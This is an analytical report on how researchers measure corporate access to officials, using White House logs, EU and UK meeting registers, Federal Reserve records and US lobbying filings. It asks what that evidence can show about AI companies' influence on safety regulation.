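Investors also had to find out about the meetings, and the White House released its logs only about three months later. According to the trade magazine CFO, Brown and Huang explained that the press covered many visits as they happened, especially those with the president and his top aides. They also found gains when the logs came out, particularly for visits that the media had not covered. This is good evidence that investors value access, but it doesn't establish that they are right to value it.

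Brown and Huang's other main test uses Donald Trump's unexpected victory in the 2016 election, which made contacts in the Obama administration much less useful. Over the next three days, the shares of companies that had visited the Obama White House did about 0.70% worse than those of similar companies that had not. The comparison controls for campaign contributions, lobbying spending and government contracts.

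The study can't fully allow for companies whose business plans fitted Obama's policies. General Electric's chief executive, Jeff Immelt, was one of the most frequent visitors, going 22 times, according to a ProMarket article. The article quotes a 2010 newspaper column that pointed out that GE and the administration both wanted a carbon trading scheme, and that GE was moving into stem cells and rail while Obama was subsidising them. A company in that position could have lost value when Trump won even if its chief executive had never visited the White House.

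The figures in the working paper of 2017, which many news reports still quote, differ from those in the published article:

| | Working paper (2017) | Published article (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 2,286 | 2,401 |
| Average gain around a meeting | 0.865% over 51 days | 0.38% over 12 days |
| Loss relative to similar companies after the 2016 election | about 0.80% | about 0.70% |

The two figures for the average gain cover different windows, so they don't contradict each other. But they show how much the reported gain depends on the window the researcher chooses. In the working paper, meetings with Obama's top aides brought a gain of 2.749% over a 70-day window.

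Brown and Huang found two possible sources of the gains, government contracts and regulatory relief. Visiting companies won more government contracts afterwards than matched companies that had not visited. In the working paper, Brown and Huang estimated that the extra profit was worth about 0.09% of the average company's value, which is only about 11% of the 51-day gain. They measured regulatory relief by the tone of news articles about regulation. ProMarket reports that visiting companies had 0.036 more positive articles in the year after a visit, compared with the year before and with similar companies. That is about one extra article for every 28 visits, and positive coverage does not establish that the rules became more favourable. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that access helps companies win contracts, but much weaker evidence that it changes regulation.

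ProMarket also describes a case from the same period that resembles the disputes over AI companies. In August 2012 a document from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, recommended suing Google. Google executives then met officials at the Commission and the White House, and the Commission closed its investigation after Google agreed to change some of its practices. According to ProMarket, the meetings probably did not directly cause the decision. Google's share price can't show whether they influenced it, because the shares would have risen on the news whatever the reason for the decision.

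### Who invites whom

In Brown and Huang's data, larger companies visited more often, as did those that gave more to Obama's campaigns, spent more on lobbying or held more government contracts. Miller (2022), in *The President Will See Whom Now*, studied which organisations presidents choose to see by matching the names of registered lobbyists with more than 7 million log entries from the Clinton and Obama administrations.

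Campaign contributions and party made a modest difference to access. Under Obama, an organisation that had made no campaign contributions in the previous two years had a 29% chance of getting at least one of its lobbyists into the White House in a given quarter, compared with 40% for one that had contributed about $97,000. Organisations in industries that lean Democratic had a 33% chance, compared with 29% for the rest. Contrary to expectation, Miller found no sign that money and party mattered more for meetings with the president and senior advisers than for meetings with junior staff.

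Miller also surveyed more than 700 lobbyists. Of those who had attended meetings at the Obama White House, 46% said their organisation always or usually started the contact, 17% said the White House did, and 37% said it varied. Former officials told Miller they worked to bring groups in, partly to win support for the president's plans and partly to head off opposition. For example, Obama's dealings with drug companies, which had reason to oppose his health care reform, helped the reform pass.

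This makes it harder to read a visit as lobbying by the visitor. A president who wants a company's support for a bill may invite its chief executive, and investors may then buy the company's shares because it clearly has the president's favour. The company may still gain some influence, since an executive whom the president asks for help can more easily ask for something in return. But a log entry doesn't show whether the official or the company was trying to persuade the other.

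### Meetings with European Commissioners

Companies seem to propose most of their meetings with European Commissioners. Biguri and Stahl requested documents about these meetings, and where they could tell who had proposed one, it was the company in 95% of cases. They studied 1,410 meetings from November 2014 to November 2019, involving 71 American and 202 EU companies. Google had the most, with 55, and Facebook and Microsoft had 30 each.

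From three days before a meeting to five days after it, American companies gained 0.67% more than the model predicted. EU companies gained 0.09% more, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Biguri and Stahl suggest that foreign companies have more to gain from meetings because they know less about how EU regulators will treat them and may fear that the regulators favour local firms.

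Two placebo tests showed no significant gain. One moved each meeting's date eight weeks earlier, and the other used the shares of a similar company that had no meetings. This makes it unlikely that American companies were simply doing well throughout the period, but a company could still time its meeting request to coincide with other good news.

To find out where the gain came from, Biguri and Stahl looked at mergers that the Commission had to approve. American buyers that had met a Commissioner were about 30% more likely to win approval without conditions than similar buyers that had not. EU buyers showed no such difference. The link is indirect, because the Commission doesn't publish meetings about individual competition cases, and its register lists hardly any meetings with the competition commissioner. Companies that can get meetings may also have better lawyers, who choose mergers that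 are easier to approve.

*Firm Lobbying in the European Union* (Wiedemann 2022), a working paper, also finds gains of 0.3% to 0.6% around meetings with the Commission. Wiedemann warns that these can't be read as effects of the meetings, since companies have some control over when they meet. The paper therefore also looks at the days on which the Commission proposed new regulations. Companies that had met the responsible commissioner in the previous year appeared to gain more than those that had not, especially when the proposal was likely to pass quickly and with few changes.

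Wiedemann's evidence is stronger on grants than on regulations. Companies meet more often with the commissioner from their own country, and Wiedemann uses this to estimate how much extra EU funding a meeting brings. The estimate is sound only if commissioners do not favour companies from their own country in other ways. Wiedemann points out that regulations are harder to study because their benefits mostly go to a whole industry rather than to the company that lobbied. The same difficulty applies to studying lobbying on AI safety rules.

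### Federal Reserve meetings, minute by minute

*Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober 2020) is the most useful model for a study of AI regulation because it connects meetings to particular rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, required American regulators to write hundreds of rules for banks and other financial companies. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, told all its staff to record their meetings with outsiders about these rules and published the records. Libgober collected 904 records, running to April 2018, and matched 770 to at least one rule. The matching took a lot of work by hand because many records had only vague descriptions of the subject and no docket number.

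Brown and Huang measured share prices around the meeting. Libgober measured them around the announcement of the rule, when investors learned what the company had actually got. Press releases gave the exact minute of the announcement for 52 proposed rules and 37 final ones. Libgober then calculated a standardised return for each company:

Y = (P_d − P₀) / (σ√d)

P₀ is the share price at the announcement, P_d is the price d minutes later, and σ is how much the price usually varies from one minute to the next. Dividing by σ√d stops volatile shares from dominating the average. For example, if a share usually varies by 5 cents a minute, it will vary by about 39 cents over an hour, so a rise of 20 cents after an hour gives a Y of about 0.5. (These numbers are invented.)

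Companies that had met with the Federal Reserve while it was drafting a rule had an average Y of about 0.5, measured from half an hour after the proposal came out. Libgober compared them with competitors that had taken no part in the rule, which had an average Y of a little under 0.2. The average was between 0.25 and 0.33 for the nearest competitors, those most similar in market value, spending on lobbying and campaigns, number of lawyers among their managers and directors, and number of analysts following them. Some of these pairs were close, such as two large regional American banks, but others were not, such as a Spanish bank and an Australian one.

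The gap between companies that had met with officials and their nearest competitors was worth $1.5 billion to $5 billion in total. The results for written comments were weaker. When the final rules came out, companies that had commented did no better than their nearest competitors, though they did better than the full set of companies.

Libgober attributes the difference to when each kind of contact happens. Dodd-Frank told the Federal Reserve to ensure that the fees banks earn on debit card payments were reasonable. The drafting staff chose a fixed cap early, and in the autumn of 2010 they surveyed 131 banks about their costs. They proposed a cap of 12 cents, the median cost in the survey. Several Federal Reserve governors questioned the idea of a cap, about 11,000 comments arrived, and a bill to repeal the provision nearly passed the Senate. The final rule raised the cap to about 21 cents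 but did not replace it with another kind of rule, so a company that wanted one had to reach the staff before they chose the cap. The three officials most involved in the drafting had attended more than half of the early meetings with outsiders, while the chairman, Ben Bernanke, had attended one.

Libgober calls the results descriptive facts rather than estimates of what lobbying achieves. A rule that suited PayPal might have come out much the same without PayPal's meetings. Investors may also have feared the worst about all the rules and been relieved when the rules appeared. And since most of the meeting records were already public, it is puzzling that share prices did not reflect the benefits earlier. The results could also understate the effect of lobbying, for example if a competitor benefits from PayPal's meetings and the gap between the two companies shrinks.

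One of Libgober's checks supports the idea that the meetings mattered. When companies that had lobbied on some rules did not lobby on another, their shares did about as well as those of inactive competitors. So the companies that lobbied were not simply better at coping with every new rule.

Another analysis, in Libgober's appendix, points the other way. It ranks each company's return against that company's returns at the same time of day on earlier days. An hour after a proposal, companies that had met the Federal Reserve ranked about 8 percentile points higher than their nearest competitors. Controlling for both lasting differences between companies and the average effect of each rule reduced the gap to 0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Eight other versions, with different market controls and announcement times, gave gaps between −1.3 and 2.6 points, and only the largest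 was clearly above zero.

These stricter comparisons leave less variation, but they are precise enough to rule out anything close to 8 points. Libgober thinks the extra controls are unnecessary because no company had unusually high returns across the rules. Even so, much of the original gap may come from which companies met the Federal Reserve and which rules they met about. The study gives good reason to look at early meetings with drafting staff, but its estimate of their value is fragile.

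### A randomized test of access

The surest way to deal with selection is to assign meetings at random. Kalla and Broockman (2016) came close to this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, working with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that supported a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group requested meetings with the offices of 191 House members from one party who had not yet sponsored the bill.

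In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns had agreed to attend. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three that were similar in voting record, ideology and other respects, and chose one office in each group at random. The email to that office described the visitors as "active political donors", and the emails to the other two described them as "concerned constituents". The emails were otherwise identical, and none claimed that the visitors had donated to the member they were asking to see.

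| Highest-ranking person who met the group | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior staff member or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The donor label barely changed the chance of getting a meeting of any kind, but it more than tripled the chance of meeting someone senior. If the label had no effect, differences as large as those in the second and third rows would occur less than 1% of the time. The counts are small, though, since 18.8% of 64 offices is 12. The difference for members of Congress themselves is less certain (p = 0.07).

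The experiment does not show why the offices responded. They may have hoped for donations, or thought that donors would know more about policy. Revealing that the visitors were donors may also have suggested that the group cared a great deal about the bill.

The experiment shows even less about what happened to the policy. Only nine of the members sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and some of those nine had never replied to the request for a meeting. The bill never came to a vote. In *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers*, a summary for the journal's website, Kalla and Broockman (2015) say they don't know whether this kind of access turns into influence. The experiment establishes that a reputation for giving money can get people meetings with senior officials, but a company still has to persuade them.

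To measure influence directly, researchers would have to choose at random which companies get meetings and then compare the rules. Libgober points out that this could mislead, because a meeting with one company may change the outcome for its competitors. A better experiment would randomise across rules, so that companies met the officials drafting some rules but not others, though no government is likely to agree to that for AI safety.

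### What carries over to AI companies

An event study needs a share price, and some of the most important AI developers have not had one. OpenAI was private when it met Kanishka Narayan in October 2025, so researchers cannot measure how the stock market reacted to that meeting. Anthropic was also private at the time. Once a developer lists its shares, researchers can study only its meetings after the listing, and they need several months of trading data to estimate α and β.

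Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have long share price histories, but AI safety rules have only a small effect on their value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weaker testing rule would save $1 billion for a company worth $3 trillion. Its shares should rise by about 0.03%. If its abnormal returns vary by 1.5 percentage points a day, a researcher using a nine-day window, as Biguri and Stahl did, would need about 90,000 meetings to tell that gain from noise. Looking only at the hour after an announcement, as Libgober did, would cut this to about 1,500 cases. There are too few large AI companies and AI safety rules to provide that many.

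A single meeting can also cover several subjects. OpenAI's meeting with Narayan covered both regulation and infrastructure. If OpenAI had been publicly traded and its shares had risen that day, the reason could have been softer regulation, a data centre deal or the minister's attention. Brown and Huang's results suggest that investors often have contracts in mind, and governments buy a great deal from AI companies.

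A rise in the share price would not show that a rule had become weaker, because a company can also gain from a stricter rule. In the debit card case, Visa and Mastercard wanted the Federal Reserve to apply its rule to newer competitors such as PayPal. Similarly, an AI developer that already runs expensive safety tests could gain from a law that forced its rivals to run them. The method measures what a rule is worth to the company, so a researcher would have to read the rule to learn whether the public was better protected.

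Comparing one developer with another also hides any gain they share. A researcher studying a ban on state AI laws could instead compare the developers it covers with technology companies it does not affect. That would show how much the ban was worth to the developers, but not whether any of them brought it about, or which ones.

The percentages from the White House and Brussels therefore can't be applied to AI safety rules, but the evidence about how access works can. Large companies and donors get more access, and officials sometimes start the contact themselves. The debit card case also suggests that researchers studying AI rules should look for the staff who choose a rule's basic form, such as audits or licences, before the public sees a draft.

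### The data an AI study would need

An AI version of Libgober's study would need an agency that writes many rules for AI developers, perhaps dozens, and records every meeting its staff hold about them, including meetings before a proposal comes out. Each record should give the date, the people present and the docket number, so that researchers would not have to do the matching by hand, as Libgober did. Records of requests that officials refused and meetings that fell through would be just as valuable, because companies that wanted access and did not get it would make a much fairer comparison group than competitors that never asked.

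The study would also need a measure of the outcome other than share price, since many developers may not have one and it is a poor guide to safety anyway. The agency could keep its drafts from before and after each round of meetings and release them once the rule was final. Researchers who did not know which companies had met the staff could then score how strict each draft was on testing, reporting and security.

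The European Commission's register comes closest to the data needed to test whether meetings pay off, because it now includes minutes, but it doesn't list refused requests. British returns leave out most of the people who draft rules. In the United States, lawsuits can still force the release of some visitor logs. ProPublica's *Here Are the White House Visitor Records* contains logs from five offices that work directly for the president, which the campaign group Property of the People obtained by suing.

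If Congress passes a law like the House draft, with its audits of the largest AI developers, some agency will probably have to write the rules. Congress could require that agency to log its staff's meetings from the day the law takes effect, as the Federal Reserve did under Dodd-Frank. The most useful records would come from the first few months, while the staff were still deciding what an audit must cover.

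## Whom AI companies meet in Brussels, London and Washington

Most of the published evidence on AI companies' access comes from counting a minister's meetings with technology companies and comparing the total with other groups' meetings or with an earlier minister's. For the second half of 2024, one count of the British government's meetings came to 28 and another to 161, because the people counting made different choices about whom to include.

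### Building a tally from one quarter

DSIT's *Ministerial gifts, hospitality, travel and meetings with external organisations* has a file for each quarter from April 2023 to March 2026. The return for October to December 2025, which lists Kanishka Narayan's meeting with OpenAI, has 223 rows for five ministers, 80 of them for Narayan, and is short enough to count by hand. Downloading the spreadsheet is safer than copying the table from the web page, because three rows lose the organisation's name when copied as plain text. The count below treats all three as Google's, because two rows with the same fault in the January to March 2025 return have purposes that mention Google.

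The next step is to merge the different names for one company. Amazon appears as Amazon, Amazon Web Services and AWS UK, so an exact search for "Amazon" finds only two of the four rows that list the company alone. Other rows name a person but no employer, such as Melanie Dawes, who runs the communications regulator Ofcom. Tim Rocktäschel, whom Narayan met twice to discuss frontier AI research, could count as an academic or as Google, because he is a professor at University College London and has also led research at Google DeepMind.

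Roundtables are harder to count. On 26 November Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, had ten rows with the same purpose, the industry's reaction to the Budget. They look like either one event or a series of short calls, and the software company Sage appears in two of them. The next day a single row on AI skills lists 14 names but only 12 organisations, because Amazon and Intuit each appear twice. Counting each row as a meeting gives the Budget discussion ten times the weight of the skills discussion, while counting each organisation separately lets large gatherings dominate the totals. Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field Appendices* (2025) avoids the problem by reporting individual and group meetings separately. One of its tables has 6,828 entries for businesses that met a UK government department, of which 5,081 come from group meetings.

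Only the purpose column indicates what a meeting was about. In the DSIT return, 75 of the 223 purposes mention AI, but only four mention AI safety or AI regulation. Those four meetings were with OpenAI, Stanford University, the Canadian research institute Mila and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Another 20 of Narayan's rows refer to the UK's AI ecosystem, which could cover safety rules or an office opening.

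The researcher then has to decide which companies count as AI developers. A narrow definition includes the six companies in the return that build large general-purpose models and sell access to them or give them away: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Cohere. A researcher could reasonably add IBM, which also trains language models. This definition suits a study of safety regulation, because the strictest proposals apply to companies like these. A wide definition includes any company that sells AI software or supplies the chips or computing power it runs on, such as the chip designer Cerebras or the computing provider CoreWeave, and is better for studying whom ministers listen to about AI.

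| Who counts | Rows searched | Matching rows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six model developers, when alone in the row | All 223 | 16 | 7% |
| The six model developers, alone or in a group | All 223 | 19 | 9% |
| The six model developers, alone or in a group | The 75 that mention AI | 7 | 9% |
| Any AI company, including chips and computing | The 75 that mention AI | About 30 | About 40% |
| Any company, investor or business group | The 75 that mention AI | 56 | 75% |

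A newspaper could accurately report that the biggest AI developers got 9% of ministers' AI meetings, or that business got 75%. Dropping the rows that do not mention AI barely changes the developers' share, but widening the definition from the six developers to all AI companies more than quadruples it. The count of 30 for all AI companies also depends on some guesses about small firms. Four rows, including Rocktäschel's, are with academics who have also worked for AI companies. Counting those rows as business would raise the 75% to 80%.

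These shares can be compared with those for online safety, a subject in the same return. Of the 13 rows that mention online safety, charities and campaign groups account for six, Ofcom for four and Meta, the only company, for three. On AI, campaign groups and unions account for only two of 75 rows, one for the Center for AI Safety and one for the Trades Union Congress. So DSIT's ministers did not favour companies on every subject. Britain also has many more charities that work on children's safety online than on advanced AI, which alone might explain the difference.

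One quarter is a small sample. Anthropic does not appear in this return, although Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor, met the company four times in the first quarter of the same year.

### The European counts

The most quoted European figure, that 66% of MEPs' 2023 meetings on the AI Act were with corporate interests, comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Parltrack, a project that collects data from the European Parliament, downloaded the records of meetings that MEPs had published by 12 October 2023. Of the 12,924 meetings held that year, Corporate Europe Observatory kept the 277 whose title or related file mentioned AI in any language. It then sorted the lobbyists into academia, civil society, industry, public bodies and trade associations, and left the category blank when it could find no public information about them.

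Industry and trade associations had 185 of the 277 meetings (67%), up from 56% of meetings on AI between 2019 and 2022. Civil society had about one in ten. Corporate Europe Observatory's press release describes these as meetings on the AI Act, but the coding rule includes any meeting about AI, even one about research funding or a company's products.

The European Commission's meetings were more lopsided. Its senior officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their cabinets (teams of personal advisers).

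In 2025, individual companies had 40% of Commission cabinet meetings on all subjects, trade associations 29% and NGOs 16%, according to a count by the news service Table.Media cited by The Good Lobby (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for fairer lobbying. Business therefore had 69% of these meetings, compared with 87% of senior officials' AI meetings in 2023. This suggests that business has an unusually large share of AI meetings, but the comparison is rough because the two counts cover different years and different sets of officials. The business share also varies a lot within the Commission. It was 84% in the cabinet of Valdis Dombrovskis, who is responsible for simplifying EU rules.

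### When the disclosure rules change

Kergueno reports 63,518 published meetings with MEPs between June 2024 and late April 2026, almost as many as the 64,151 in the entire previous five-year term. The monthly rate rose to about 2.7 times its earlier level. Kergueno attributes the increase to reforms that required every MEP to publish their meetings. Previously, the requirement applied mainly to MEPs with a formal role, such as those drafting the Parliament's position on a bill.

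A company that appeared 20 times a year under the old rules could therefore appear 54 times a year under the new ones without holding any more meetings. The Commission's records have the same break. It has logged 27,523 meetings since December 2024, more than in the previous five years, largely because many more officials must now publish their meetings.

Trends in individual companies' meetings need the same caution. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* quotes a finding that Meta met far-right MEPs once in the last parliamentary term and 38 times so far in this one. Meta has probably stepped up its contacts, since the meetings cluster around a proposal to loosen EU digital rules, but the 38-to-1 ratio doesn't show by how much. The increase is far larger than the average effect of the new disclosure rules,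 but that average combines MEPs who already published all their meetings with others who published none. If far-right MEPs were mostly in the second group, Meta could have met them often before without leaving a record. The far right also won more seats in 2024, so there were more far-right MEPs to meet.

When a rule change makes more officials publish their meetings, researchers can avoid mistaking the extra records for more lobbying by following only officials whose duty to publish did not change. Commissioners' cabinets have published their meetings since 2014, so the wider rule can't explain why NGOs' share of cabinet meetings fell from 22% in the previous term to 16% in 2025. The Good Lobby links the fall to the Commission's move from environmental policy to competitiveness, on which fewer NGOs work. Researchers can also compare the growth in a company's meetings with the growth for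 everyone else who lobbies the same officials.

Only slightly over half of MEPs log organisations under the names used in the Transparency Register. The campaign group Transparency International EU appears under three different names in their records. Automatically matching these records to the register will therefore miss many meetings, and may miss more for small groups than for Google.

Comparing counts of different kinds of meetings can also suggest a false trend. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* cites a count of 146 meetings, on any subject, between technology companies and the Commission in the first half of 2025. The 97 meetings counted for 2023 were about AI and could be with anybody, so the two figures can't be compared to show a rise.

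### Twenty-eight meetings or 161

The British tallies overlap more than their totals suggest:

| Source | Period | Who in government | Who from outside | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | July to December 2024 | Peter Kyle | People close to or representing the technology sector | 28 |
| Democracy for Sale | July to December 2024 | All ministers, and senior officials in two departments | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, plus two lobby groups | 161 |
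| Tech.eu | January to March 2025 | Peter Kyle | Google, Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia | 15 |

The Guardian's *Minister accused of being too close to big tech* (2025) found that Kyle had met the tech sector nearly 70% more often than his predecessor, Michelle Donelan. Kyle had 28 meetings in his first six months in office, which implies about 17 for Donelan over a similar period. New ministers introduce themselves in their first months, which may explain some of the difference.

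Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, an investigation by a British news site, added together 90 ministerial meetings with the five companies, 47 meetings between those companies and senior officials at DSIT and the Cabinet Office, and 24 ministerial meetings with the lobby groups TechUK and the Startup Coalition. City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back* described the total as "161 meetings with Big Tech", although it includes meetings with the Startup Coalition, which represents start-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the five companies, so the largest British total leaves out two of the companies with the most at stake in safety rules.

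Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) reported that Kyle's meetings with seven American companies rose from 10 in late 2024 to 15 in early 2025. Counting the meetings in DSIT's return (2025) also gives 15, excluding a public talk on diversity at a Google event and a Californian roundtable that included Google and Meta executives. One of the 15 was a ceremony at which Kyle signed a partnership agreement with Anthropic.

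The dates in the return help explain the rise. Four of the meetings took place between 6 and 8 January, listed in the return as a "sequence" of talks on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government launched five days later. Another four were on 10 February, the opening day of the AI summit in Paris, and three were on Kyle's trip to San Francisco in March. These 11 meetings, of 15 in total, gave companies real opportunities to talk to the minister, but they are a poor guide to how often he would meet them in an ordinary quarter.

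### Counting visits to the White House

In the best-known American count, the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability reported in 2016 that people from Google and companies linked to it had made 427 visits to the Obama White House between January 2009 and October 2015, more than one a week.

Brown and Huang counted 2,401 meetings for the whole S&P 1500 over roughly the same years. Google's total is more than a sixth of that, but the ratio overstates its share of big business's access because Brown and Huang counted only top executives, while the Google count included lobbyists and other staff, who visit far more often.

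A comparison with AI companies under President Biden would have to apply one of those rules to both periods. It would also need a way to count group events, which were the most prominent visits by AI executives. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House, and on 21 July the leaders of seven AI companies came to announce voluntary safety commitments. The log has a separate row for each visitor, so the July event could add seven or more visits to a tally, although it was a single event that the government had arranged. The second Trump administration does not publish its log, so nobody can extend the series past January 2025.

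### What the meetings were about

Ministers meet AI companies as investors, suppliers and employers, as well as companies they might regulate. Five of Kyle's 28 meetings were about online disinformation during the summer 2024 riots, and all five took place in early August. According to the Guardian, almost all the others were about investment or opportunities. It mentions one on AI regulation, also in August, with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others. In the late 2025 return, 15 of the 75 rows on AI concern infrastructure and four concern AI safety or regulation.

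Officials also buy from these companies. UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025) counted at least eight meetings between DSIT officials and Google in the last quarter of 2024, more than with any other company. Some of them were about using AI in government. DSIT's equivalent return for late 2025 lists six meetings between one senior official and the same group of four suppliers. Another official's entries include four conversations with people interested in a job at the department. Treating every row as lobbying would count all of these.

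The subject officials record for a meeting can also leave out much of what was discussed. DSIT's return lists the purpose of Kyle's 10 February 2025 meeting with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the coming partnership agreement and the UK's AI ecosystem. The internal papers Tech.eu obtained show that the two also discussed the Paris summit and the direction of future summits. Other meetings with Anthropic that quarter dealt with AI's energy demands and the renaming of the AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute.

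A meeting's stated purpose can leave out what was discussed. In September 2024 Kyle and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, held an "introductory meeting" with Amazon Web Services, which a researcher coding by stated purpose would have classed as a courtesy call. According to papers obtained by Democracy for Sale, the company's chief executive asked about the Competition and Markets Authority, which was investigating the company, and Kyle said he "would advocate" for Amazon. Later that month the authority decided not to pursue Amazon's investment in Anthropic, though it kept open a separate inquiry into cloud computing. The papers don't show whether Kyle raised the matter with the authority, or whether doing so affected its decision.

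Freedom of information requests fill only some of these gaps. *FOI2025-00300*, DSIT's partial release of papers on Kyle's meetings, includes the briefing for the August roundtable on AI regulation but no record of what anyone said there. DSIT released no papers from Kyle's meeting with Amazon in July 2024. Such requests don't cover MEPs, so researchers depend on what MEPs choose to tell them. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT to her and asked for "flexibility", and that Microsoft's ethics team had argued for voluntary commitments.

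### Who asked for the meeting

Neither the British returns nor the EU's public lists have a column for who proposed a meeting. In the Brussels cases that Biguri and Stahl could trace, the company nearly always proposed it, but the British papers show requests from both sides. Anthropic requested a meeting with Kyle and the prime minister, Keir Starmer. But when Kyle met Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, Kyle asked for a follow-up discussion about artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at any task. In July 2024 Hassabis had agreed to act as an industry "sense check" on the government's work on AI, including legislation and safety.

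A third party may also suggest a meeting. The Guardian reports that in September 2024 Tony Blair suggested that Kyle meet the Ellison Institute of Technology, funded by Larry Ellison, who also funds Blair's institute. DSIT's return for early 2025 lists a meeting between Lord Vallance, the science minister, and the Ellison Institute, and another in which Kyle received an update on its work. Those entries do not mention Blair's suggestion, which may not have been the reason for either meeting.

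These differences matter for safety policy. A minister who invites Hassabis to explain a risk is gathering evidence, while a company that asks to see the minister before a bill comes out is probably trying to shape the bill. One meeting can serve both purposes, because a company consulted as an expert also has an interest in what the government decides.

### The officials' defence and the critics' case

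Kyle gave the fullest defence of frequent contact in July 2025, at an event run by Google. In *Peter Kyle's speech at Google Cloud Summit London*, Kyle (2025) said that meeting technology companies "is the job", as is meeting regulators, the creative industries and the families of people harmed by social media. He argued that the meetings help Britain prepare for developments at the frontier of AI and negotiate better terms for the £21 billion a year the public sector spends on technology. He said his 28 meetings in six months came to about two a week, but the average was about one. A DSIT spokesperson has also pointed to the nearly two million people who work in the sector and to £44 billion of investment in AI.

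Critics object more to who is left out than to the contact itself. UKAI, a trade body for British AI firms, complains that a handful of global companies can influence the prime minister's office directly while thousands of smaller ones go unheard. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Democracy for Sale that people in civil society find it harder to talk to this government about technology than they did to the last one. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of a parliamentary committee, welcomed Kyle's interest in the sector but wanted him to hear from a wider range of businesses.

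The late 2025 return, which covers a period after Kyle had left the department, partly supports each side. Ministers did meet child safety charities, musicians, unions and academics, as Kyle said the job requires. On AI, though, three-quarters of the meetings were with businesses, and the campaign groups that follow AI closely barely appear. The case for meeting companies is strongest on investment and procurement, where the government needs to deal with them directly. It is weaker on safety rules, where officials need technical facts from developers but also need someone able to check them. The return has only four entries on that subject in three months, and only one of them is for a company. The returns also omit most meetings held by special advisers, the ministers' political aides.

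### Access and requests

Neff's complaint is about how readily the government agrees to meet people, and a register can't confirm or refute it, because it lists only the meetings that took place. If companies send most of the requests, they will get most of the meetings even from an official who treats everyone alike. The relationship is simple:

(company meetings ÷ civil society meetings) = (company requests ÷ civil society requests) × (company acceptance rate ÷ civil society acceptance rate)

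Corporate Europe Observatory counted 84 meetings about AI between senior Commission officials and companies or trade associations in 2023, and 12 with civil society groups, a ratio of 7 to 1. If business sent seven times as many requests as civil society, officials accepted both at the same rate. If it sent only 1.7 times as many, officials were about four times as likely to accept a request from business. The 1.7 is the ratio of business organisations to NGOs in the EU's Transparency Register (47% and 27% of entries). It is only a stand-in for the ratio of requests, since companies with large Brussels offices surely ask more often than the average NGO, and officials also initiate some meetings themselves.

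The remedy for unequal access depends on whether officials refuse NGOs' meeting requests or NGOs seldom make them. An official who turns down NGOs and accepts companies can change that policy directly. If NGOs seldom ask because they have few staff and nobody who understands model testing, even an impartial official will hear mostly from companies unless the government seeks out other views or pays for them. A low number of requests may also reflect past refusals, because groups stop asking when they expect to be turned down.

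To separate the two, a researcher needs the meeting requests that officials declined. Departmental inboxes and diaries should hold some of these, so a freedom of information request could ask for every meeting request an AI minister's office received in one quarter, with the sender, date and reply. For a safety rule, the most informative comparison would be between AI developers and independent safety researchers who asked to discuss the same draft in the same weeks.

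## Counting AI lobbying from disclosure filings

Most claims about the size of the AI lobby come from American lobbying filings because these, unlike registers of meetings, include sums of money. Analysts using the same LD-2 forms have reported that 3,570 people lobbied on AI in 2025, that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, and that 11 technology companies spent $105 million on lobbying. These are reasonable counts, but none is the amount that companies spent to influence AI policy, because the form has no line for it.

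### Finding the filings about AI

Filers choose a general issue code for each part of their lobbying from a fixed list, which includes taxes, trade, health and defense but not AI. Public Citizen points out that clients lobbying on AI choose a broader code and mention AI in the free text on line 16. The codes are a poor guide to AI lobbying because the computer industry code, which OpenAI and Anthropic both use, also covers lobbying unrelated to AI, and a hospital group that lobbies on medical AI may well file under health.

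Most analysts instead search the free text for keywords, and their results depend on which words they choose. Public Citizen searched for AI, data centres and a handful of other terms, such as "large language model". *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, from the subscription news service Bloomberg Government, used 33 terms, including "big data", "internet of things" and "smart glasses" but not "data center". A power company that reported lobbying only on data centres would therefore count towards Public Citizen's total but not Bloomberg Government's, and one that mentioned only smart glasses would probably count only towards Bloomberg Government's.

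Some keywords have more than one meaning. When cainhillier searched recent filings, "safety" appeared in lobbying about both protecting children online and AI systems that escape human control. A search for federal preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law, returned mostly filings about financial institutions and almost nothing about AI. Preemption became a major issue for AI only in mid-2025.

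Bill numbers avoid this ambiguity. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, and an analyst could search the filings for each number. But a large bill can contain a small AI provision. The failed 2025 ban on state AI laws, for example, was part of a tax-and-spending bill (Bloomberg Government, *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, 2025). Most companies that listed that bill were probably interested in taxes. A draft also has no number until a member introduces it, so a search by number misses lobbying at the stage when the text is easiest to change.

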